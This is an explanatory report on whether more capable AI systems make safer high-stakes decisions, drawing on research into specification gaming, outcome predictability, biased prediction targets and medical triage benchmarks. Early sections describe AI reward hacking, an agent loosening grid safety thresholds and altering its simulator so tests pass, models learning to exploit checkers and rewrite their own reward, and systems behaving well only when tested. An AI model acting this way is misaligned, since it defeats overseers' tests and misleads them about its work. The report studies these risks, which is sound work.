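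The kind of training also affects how often models exploit such flaws. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a 170 per cent rise would take a rate of 5 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Models also exploited flaws more often when set to reason at length, though the effect varied between the eight test environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small puzzle worlds where the visible score leaves out a hidden safety goal. Training models directly on the visible score widened the gap between that score and how well they met the hidden goal, in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

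Together, the results suggest that general ability helps a model understand a goal, while training it hard on a flawed score teaches it to exploit the flaw. The evidence is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed a 2025 experiment on reasoning models and rated its support for the claim only "Weakly plausible", partly because of doubts about the experiment's prompts. A model that rewrites a software test may also behave differently when it assesses a disability benefit claim.

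How much any remaining gap matters depends on how bad the outcomes of exploiting it can be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that these outcomes can be catastrophic if the agent is capable enough. In their example, an agent maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, neither of which an incompetent agent could do.

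They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe goal must contain. In its simplest form the result is

I ≥ D / α

where I is that information in bits, and α is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D measures the distance between two probabilities, the chance of a safe outcome under a random goal and the chance the designer requires. Suppose a random goal leads to a safe outcome one time in 100 and the designer requires one in two. D is then about 2.3 bits. If α is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes and easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger. They think a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion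 therefore depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, and nobody has measured that.

The result also assumes a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues say the result doesn't directly cover models that stop learning before deployment, as today's usually do. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with an imperfect goal can still improve on the starting point if its capability is limited enough, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The second row of the benefits-office table is an example.

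Most high-risk decisions give a system few ways to exploit a flawed goal. A credit model, for example, may only be able to approve or refuse an application. An agent that also decides which documents to request, when to send reminders and when to close a file has many more options, so this argument applies mainly to agents that run a whole process.

### Errors that are harder to catch

A reviewer who checks a system that is wrong one time in ten will soon find an error. If the system is wrong one time in 200, the same reviewer may work all day without finding one and start to skim. The errors may also be more convincing. Older software might assign a debt for months in which the claimant plainly had no income, whereas a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong decision. Carlini adds that people usually say when a task is beyond them, while a model will attempt it without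 warning. In *SpecBench*, weaker and stronger models scored almost equally well on the visible tests, so no one could have told sound programs from brittle ones from those scores alone.

However, the harm from reviewers catching fewer errors is limited. Suppose an old system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, leaving 5 per cent of decisions wrong. A new system that is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases is better even if reviewers catch none of its errors. But if reviewers caught 95 per cent of the old system's errors, only 0.5 per cent of decisions would be left wrong, and the new system would be worse unless they caught at least 75 per cent of its errors. The argument is therefore strongest where human checks already work well.

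A well-calibrated system could also help reviewers by sending them the cases it is least certain about. This would catch many errors, but not those the system makes with great confidence.

### The same error in many places

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that AI could be less error-prone than people and still cause larger accidents, because a failure in a connected system may bring down the whole system. For example, 100 hospitals might each use triage software with a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year. If their systems are independent, they can expect about one fault a year between them, and all 100 will practically never fail together. If they share one system, the average is the same, but all 100 will fail together in about one year out of every 100.

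The shared system is more dangerous only if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones. In emergency care they probably do, because a hospital in trouble normally sends patients to its neighbours, which would be failing too. Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. Carlini imagines fraudsters who find a string of characters that makes a bank's model approve bad loans. They could use it in thousands of applications, whereas they would have to deceive human loan officers one at a time.

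Shared errors are also easier to find and fix. If someone collected the records of a hundred hospitals, a pattern that one hospital would need years to see could show up in days, and a single update would then correct the error everywhere.

A simple credit score that every lender buys has the same effect, so the problem does not require greater capability. Greater capability could widen it, though, if one general model becomes good enough for lenders, landlords and employers alike. A person could then be refused a loan, a flat and a job because of the same misreading of their file.

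### Systems that can predict their overseers

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that misbehaviour will be much harder to uncover once models develop situational awareness (knowledge of their circumstances, such as how people train and check them). A system that can tell a test from a real case could behave well only in the test. This threatens the main argument for testing before use, because even 3,000 test cases without an error reveal little if the system treats real cases differently.

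The argument holds only if the system has aims that differ from those of its overseers, recognises when nobody is checking, and pursues its aims consistently enough to matter. The best evidence so far is for a modest version of the second condition. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how far models learned to predict what an automatic checker would accept and to find ways around it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10, and models from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The small model exploited the checker at a rate of 8 per cent, and the larger ones at 45 to 50 per cent. Safety training appeared to suppress some of the exploitation without removing the ability to predict the checker.

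*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also describes a 2024 experiment in which models were trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of them then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. The review notes that such a sequence of training tasks may never occur outside a laboratory.

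*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) challenges the third condition. It splits a model's errors into bias and variance, using the same formula as research on noise in human judgement. A model that consistently pursued a wrong aim would show mostly bias, but the paper argues that AI failures often come from inconsistency, which is measured as variance. In one artificial setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. On this view, the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the deliberate pursuit of a wrong aim.

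A system may wrongly send a patient home because it is inconsistent or because it consistently pursues a wrong aim. The patient suffers the same harm either way, but the hospital is more likely to notice inconsistency, because staff can detect it by giving the system the same case several times. A system that consistently pursues a wrong aim will give the same wrong answer each time, so this test won't reveal the error.

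### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that would remain even if every system did what its designers intended. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people's work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid provoking them. If AI did most of this work, states and companies would lose those reasons, and people would have less economic power to defend their interests.

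Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a partial precedent. These states are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them. AI could also weaken two other restraints. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and officials and judges can use discretion when a rule produces a cruel result. If a state automated these jobs, it might make fewer errors by its own standards while those standards drifted away from what people need, and an audit of its error rate would not detect the drift.

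Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions might not keep one another in check. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state could tax the profits and share them out, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their wealth to shape the law, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

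The scenario requires AI to replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenario also requires institutions to serve people mainly because the institutions need them. But democracies pay pensions to citizens who will never work again, and Norway has remained a democracy with a generous welfare state despite its oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that both commitments developed in societies that relied on most people's work. No country has yet had to keep them without that reliance.

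## The case that capability is not the deciding factor

A third group doubts that capability will make a large difference, though those who hope for safer decisions and those who fear worse ones agree that it will. They argue that some outcomes are close to unpredictable, that institutions often predict the wrong thing, that a correct prediction may help nobody, and that a person can be entitled to an explanation, and to someone who is accountable for it, even when the decision is right. One way to test these arguments is to ask whether they would still hold if the system were perfectly accurate.

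### Lives that are hard to predict

Child-protection agencies, courts and employers act on guesses about how someone's life will go. The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017, is the best-known attempt to measure how good such guesses can be. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

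The contest used a study of thousands of families, each followed since the birth of a child in a large US city around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the child's main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. Participants could fit their models to the true outcomes for half of the families. The organisers held back the other half's outcomes for scoring.

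The score was R², which compares a model with a guess that ignores everything about the family:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than from guessing the average, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

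A formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or a close substitute. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they mostly failed on the same families. This suggests that the choice of method was not what limited their accuracy.

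In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, in case the original six had been an unlucky choice. They tried up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were far more predictable, such as a teenager's height (about 0.6) and the household's income (0.53). For the median outcome, the elaborate models improved R² by only 0.01 over a formula with a single variable. These results are preliminary, come from half of the sample, and don't cover the newest methods.

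A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, particularly when the event is rare. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, about 6 per cent of the families in the Challenge's training data had faced eviction, and R² values are hard to compare between outcomes that differ in frequency. Suppose a model can separate the tenth of families with a 20 per cent risk of eviction from the rest, whose risk is about 4.4 per cent. Its R² is only about 0.04, yet a city could sensibly use it to decide which families to offer free legal advice. A landlord who used it to reject applicants would turn away four families who would not have been evicted for every one that would. By the threshold rule, the city can act on a much lower probability than the landlord, because needless advice does far less harm than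 a needless refusal. Poor predictability is therefore a better objection to systems that punish or exclude people than to systems that offer them help.

### What a better model cannot remove

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the person's record and f(X) the prediction, then

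E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Prediction error has two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical, and learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A more capable model can shrink the learning error, in principle to zero, but it can't reduce the irreducible error, because nothing in the record tells these people apart.

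Some of the events that made the predictions wrong happened after the children were nine. One girl had been doing well, but after her father died and her mother became depressed, she began to struggle and eventually dropped out of high school. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75, but the best algorithm had predicted 3.15. The survey also didn't record some facts that existed at the time, such as the elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school every morning. Collecting more of these facts would lower the irreducible error, but each new variable also makes the pattern harder to learn from a few thousand families, so the total error could rise.

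"Perfectly accurate" can therefore describe either a system that makes the best possible use of the record or one that would have foreseen the father's death. The argument still holds for the first kind, because it would have missed the death. The second kind would refute the argument, but greater capability alone will not produce it.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the error in predicting births comes from chance. In the contest it describes, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years, and some teams could use government records on nearly six million people. The best model based on those records found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it picked had one. Its F1 score, the harmonic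 mean of these two shares, was 0.59. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues then simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and estimated that this alone would limit an ideal model to a score between about 0.88 and 0.96. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from missing information, imperfect methods or kinds of chance that the simulation left out.

One team in that contest trained a language model on life histories written as text. The model scored 0.57, slightly below the winning method, an ensemble of decision trees. A survey with known outcomes for fewer than 1,400 people produced better predictions than the national records, even when the researchers compared the two on the same individuals. Much of the advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children. Most of the survey-based models predicted no better than a formula that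 used only the answer to that question.

The contest took place in 2024, and newer language models may do better. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. It correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happened in 35.3 per cent of cases, against 15.0 per cent for the best conventional method. Most of the gain was in timing, since the model predicted the type of event correctly in 61.6 per cent of cases, against 58.2 per cent. Richer text may also raise the limit on how accurate predictions can be. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports the result in its title using essays by Britons born in 1958, though it is unclear whether it would hold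 for today's pupils.

Lundberg and colleagues point out that their formula applies to any prediction, including one that a social worker makes from experience. If nobody can foresee which child will come to harm, replacing the software with a person won't help, and the agency has reason to avoid drastic action based on anyone's forecast. The ceiling matters less for decisions about the present, such as whether a patient has ketoacidosis tonight, which a blood test can settle.

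### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A system can predict its target well and still do harm because somebody chose the wrong target. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published the standard example in 2019, a study of software that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with serious health needs, but the software, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical spending.

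At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software was well calibrated for spending in both groups, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care.

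A more accurate forecast of spending would not have removed the gap. Suppose a white patient's care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, care for a Black patient with the same number of conditions costs $1,800 less in total, and the programme admits everybody whose spending will reach $10,000. Even if every forecast were exact, a white patient would qualify with five conditions and a Black patient would need six.

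| Chronic conditions | White patient's spending | Black patient's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 (admitted) | $10,200 (admitted) |

Greater accuracy can widen the gap between Black and white patients when the prediction target is itself unfair. If less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a program that selects patients using a perfect forecast of spending can admit a white patient with five conditions and reject a Black patient with five. A crude formula that only counted conditions would give both the same score.

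Obermeyer and his colleagues also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was spending, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This change did not require a more capable model. The theorems on incomplete goals assume a system that reshapes things to raise its score, but this software did damage just by ranking patients.

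A capable system might notice a bad target. A language model that reviewed the hospital's plan could warn that spending is a poor measure of need where access to care is unequal. *SpecBench* offers some support for this, since it found that stronger coding agents were better at inferring the purpose of their tests. But a model that only returns scores gives no such warning, and a warning helps only if somebody with authority over the software acts on it. Obermeyer's team persuaded the software's maker to try a target that combined health with spending, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent.

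For some targets there is no factual mistake to notice. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita asks whether a patient's overall health should count for more than age or time on the waiting list when allocating donated kidneys. Two hospitals could reasonably give different answers, and a perfect forecast of each patient's survival would not show which was right. The argument about targets therefore holds however accurate the system becomes, as long as accuracy means correctly predicting whatever the institution chose.

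### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticises the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. It describes seven flaws that recur in such systems, including that they predict the wrong target, that prediction has limits, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Because the flaws are so common, the paper argues that developers should have to show that a system is legitimate, instead of critics having to show that it isn't.

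For example, a model can estimate which defendants will miss court, and a judge deciding bail can respond by jailing those with the highest scores. But some people miss court because they forget the date or misread the summons. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that a clearer summons form and text-message reminders reduced missed appearances for minor offences in New York City by 13 to 21 per cent. That is more than half the largest reduction in the bail study's simulation, though the simulation covered a different group of defendants. The city achieved this without predicting anyone's behaviour or jailing anyone.

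Juan Carlos Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) treats better prediction as one possible use of an agency's money and derives conditions under which the agency would do more good by helping more people than by choosing them more accurately. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 households behind on their rent will lose their homes unless they get help. A lawyer would save 80 of those 200, and the city can pay for lawyers for 50 households. A lawyer saves 40 per cent of the at-risk households that get one, except in the last row.

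| Choice | Households with a lawyer | At-risk households reached | Homes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Perfect forecast of eviction | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Present model, three times the budget | 150 | 75 | 30 |
| Perfect forecast of whom a lawyer would save | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A perfect forecast of eviction doubles the benefit, but tripling the budget increases it more. The forecast may still be the better buy, since software could well cost less than legal help for another 100 households. The last row gives the strongest support for capability, but it requires a forecast of who would benefit from help. Nobody can observe the same household both with and without a lawyer, so even with a very capable model, an agency would normally need an experiment to learn who benefits.

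In 2023, Perdomo and three colleagues found a similar limit in Wisconsin, where public schools use a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately in nearly a decade of data. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, even if the scores for individual pupils were highly accurate.

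Supporters of better prediction can answer that some decisions require little more than an accurate forecast. Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues compared such cases in 2015 to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where you only need to know whether it will rain. Emergency triage is often similar, because doctors know how to treat ketoacidosis and the hard part is recognising who has it. AI could also predict the effects of the decision itself. Adler, Antoine and Varshney, in *A Line in the Sand*, suggest a courtroom tool that would estimate the risk that prison poses to a particular defendant. On this evidence, capability matters most where an effective response already exists and the institution can afford to give it to everyone who needs it.

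### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Suppose a benefits office correctly refuses a claim but gives no reasons. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher, argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that this wrongs the claimant, because people need explanations to defend their own interests against an institution that has power over them. They need to know the rules so they can plan, and how the office applied those rules so they can challenge a mistake or unfair treatment.

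If a system were perfectly accurate, claimants would have no misapplied rules to challenge, although they couldn't know this without some explanation. The rest of Vredenburgh's argument would still hold, because claimants would need to know what to change before applying again and might think the rule itself unjust.

Software may explain its decisions better than a tired official. An office can rerun a claim through the software with one figure changed and truthfully tell the claimant that an income $200 lower would have led to approval, whereas an official can only guess what they would have decided. A language model can explain that result in plain words at any hour, but its explanations are less reliable without such a test. DeVita thinks that in medicine the reasoning behind a conclusion matters as well as its correctness, and cites research in which a GPT model often gave flawed reasons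 for correct clinical answers. But he also observes that people often rationalise their decisions afterwards, so an official's stated reasons may be no more faithful.

Some people want a human to make the decision however good the explanation is. Adler and colleagues call for a moratorium on uses of AI in criminal justice that would affect anyone's liberty. They rely partly on technical failings that better engineering might fix, such as invented facts and systems that only pretend to follow instructions. They also raise an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve, quoting Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, who says that when you are responsible for people's lives, "there are things you shouldn't do".

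In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq rejected this demand as a general right. He concluded that none of the grounds he considered justified it: accuracy, participation and reason-giving, individual treatment, or the wider effects on society. He proposed instead an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could use to deal with most complaints about due process, privacy and discrimination.

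Huq's proposal still requires someone to be accountable for the machine. A court can question an official who wrongly detains people, and the official's employer can dismiss that official. Neither measure works on software, but the law can hold the agency responsible for the systems it uses. That protects the people affected only if someone at the agency has both the power to change the system and a reason to do so, and a high accuracy score doesn't give anyone that power or reason.

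A right to a human decision also does harm if people make more mistakes than the system. If judges wrongly jail 300 people a year and a well-tested system would wrongly jail 200, reserving the decision for judges means that 100 more people are wrongly jailed each year. Someone who believes that only a person may send another person to jail can accept that, but the additional people jailed might not. A court could let each defendant choose between the judge and the system, though defendants would presumably pick whichever they expected to be more lenient.

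## Whether newer models make fewer dangerous errors: evidence from medicine

Medicine provides the most direct evidence on whether more capable models make safer decisions, because doctors can often agree on what a patient needed and how harmful a different choice could be. Researchers have used written test cases, hospital records and trials with working clinicians. With written cases, or vignettes, they can give many models the same patient and change one detail at a time, but no real patient is affected by the answers. Hospital records describe real patients, but often the only decision to compare a model's answer with is the treating doctor's. A live trial can show whether care improves, but the model is often out of date by the time the trial ends.

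### Potential harm in specialist consultations

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark that measures potential harm instead of medical knowledge. The cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent electronically to specialists. Physicians rewrote 100 of these questions, ten from each of ten specialties, so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists also chose ten variants that changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 test items.

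For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or stopping a drug, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, where 1 means that taking the action could do severe harm and 9 means that omitting it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. A language model then checks each system's answer against the list. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

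Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent if nothing had been recommended. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, calling her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion, but more slowly and with other drugs to dampen the reaction.

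An omission is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong recommendation. It may matter less when a doctor reads the answer, since the doctor may order the missing test anyway, but a patient who asks a chatbot directly has no doctor to fill the gaps. The grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

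The benchmark's overall score also contains a value judgement. It counts a moderate error as eight times as bad as a mild one and a severe error as 24 times as bad. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models, but a hospital may prefer other ratios.

### Whether general ability predicts safety

In an early version of NOHARM, the models' safety scores correlated at 0.61 and 0.64 with their scores on existing benchmarks, so benchmark scores accounted for about 37 and 41 per cent of the variation in safety scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a buyer who picked the model with the better benchmark score from a random pair would get the safer one about seven times in ten. The latest version keeps the 100 core cases and adds the 1,000 variants and newer models, but it does not recalculate the correlations or estimate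 separate effects of model size and release date.

The four clinical tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation), did better than the best general models. Their advantage shows that a system's safety depends on what its makers build around the model as well as on the model itself. However, a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues reports in its title that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

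Every system in NOHARM scored worse on the variants, which changed only irrelevant details. Researchers found similar noise among judges and underwriters. A second model could catch some of the errors, particularly if it was strong and came from a different company. Having another company's model review an answer improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own.

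*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) did find that larger and newer models were safer among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4 per cent of their responses, as judged by GPT-5.4. The median violation rate was 72.8 per cent for open-weight models and 23.7 per cent for proprietary ones.

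The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Nakao and Takemoto tested whether a model refuses instructions to do harm. In NOHARM, a doctor asks an honest question and the model has to work out what the patient needs. A model could refuse all 270 harmful instructions and still fail to recommend the blood test that would reveal a dangerous infection.

Some instructions in the robot study are also ambiguous. One tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately, which could be a crime or a nurse's proper order, depending on who is speaking. Nakao and Takemoto also compared 14 medical models with the general models they were based on. The additional medical training did not significantly improve safety overall.

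Older evidence suggests that a newer model can be safer than its predecessor but still less safe than other tools. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used the cases of 37 emergency patients. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 41 per cent of cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in 22 per cent. Of two conventional symptom checkers, WebMD did so in 19 per cent and Ada in 14 per cent. With 37 patients, the gap between Ada and ChatGPT 4.0 is only three cases, so it may be due to chance.

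### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public about symptoms. In February, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the service had recommended less urgent care than was needed in 33 of 64 emergencies (52 per cent).

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that also included test results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

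The 64 emergencies were 16 variations on each of four vignettes, and those four described only two conditions. The misses were very unevenly spread.

| Emergency | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The headline figure of 52 per cent is the average of 88 per cent for asthma and 16 per cent for ketoacidosis, so testing two other conditions could have produced a very different figure. In a further test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service missed none of 128 emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness will develop.

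The service often had the relevant fact but gave it too little weight. In an asthma case, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some ketoacidosis cases, it treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. This may be why additional test results made its advice on ketoacidosis worse, although they raised its accuracy across all the clear-cut cases from 54.6 to 77.9 per cent.

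Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure that has little to do with medical knowledge. In one test, a 27-year-old patient said they had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 runs when the message contained nothing else of note, but in none of the 16 runs when it also included normal blood results. In a follow-up test of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the helpline appeared for only four.

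Part of the measured failure may come from the test itself. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes to six leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompts, the models missed 8 of 48 emergencies (17 per cent), all on the asthma vignette without test results. ChatGPT Health had missed one of four emergencies on the same basic versions, so the fair comparison is 17 per cent with 25 per cent, and the second figure comes from a single missed vignette.

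Fraile Navarro and colleagues then rewrote the vignettes in words a patient might use and let the models answer freely, and the models then appeared to miss 50 per cent of the emergencies. In every miss, the model had told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders scored as the option of 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also asked the patient to check or report something and gave advice that depended on the result. In a real chat the patient could reply, but the test ended after one message.

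In another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The same model can therefore look reliable or dangerous depending on which format a test uses.

Across all 60 vignettes, the six models gave an acceptable answer 81.8 per cent of the time with the original prompts, against 80.0 per cent for ChatGPT Health. The answer key may be part of the reason the difference is so small, because a better model can't score much higher where doctors disagree about the right answer. A physician reviewed 15 answers on which their own rating had differed from the key or from both automatic graders. The level of care the physician considered appropriate was within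 the key's accepted range in only six of them.

### Changing the threshold instead of the model

Yamin and colleagues used the same vignettes to test whether the missed emergencies reflected poor medical judgement or a poor decision threshold. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and compared it with the recommendation the models gave in a separate conversation. Their main analysis covered the 64 emergencies and 512 cases that were clearly not emergencies.

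In the main comparison, all the models were very good at ranking emergencies above other cases, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99, including GPT-5-mini, the small model on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48 per cent of the emergencies and needlessly referred about 10 per cent of the other cases. The other model families caught 94 to 100 per cent of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12 to 28 per cent of the other cases.

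Whether the second pattern is safer overall depends on how common emergencies are. The table below applies the ends of these ranges to a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 100 of whom have an emergency. The pairings in the last two rows are illustrative.

| System | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (catches 48%, needlessly refers 10%) | 52 | 990 |
| Cautious model (catches 94%, needlessly refers 12%) | 6 | 1,188 |
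| Very cautious model (catches 100%, needlessly refers 28%) | 0 | 2,772 |

The cautious model catches 46 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health but causes 198 more needless trips, or about four for each additional emergency, which most people would accept. The very cautious model catches the last six emergencies but causes another 1,584 needless trips, or 264 for each. That could be reasonable for a disease that kills within hours, but in a crowded hospital the extra visitors could delay other people's treatment.

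Yamin and colleagues also told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. When they told GPT-5-mini it was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in needless referrals. A hospital could write such an instruction in an afternoon, without waiting for a better model.

Lowering the threshold alone would normally catch more emergencies but also send more people to hospital needlessly. Needless referrals did not increase, which suggests that stating the priority also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues similarly caution that the threshold explains only part of the gap, because even at the same rate of needless referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. They couldn't investigate the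 rest of the gap directly, because OpenAI has not disclosed the product's instructions and safeguards, and the version tested is no longer available.

More capable models were easier to steer. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with very little reasoning, whereas GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly changed its decisions, however extreme the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their decisions in the right direction, but by less than the ratios required. Without a stated ratio, the models' implied priorities varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that upgrades its model could therefore change its triage policy without knowing it.

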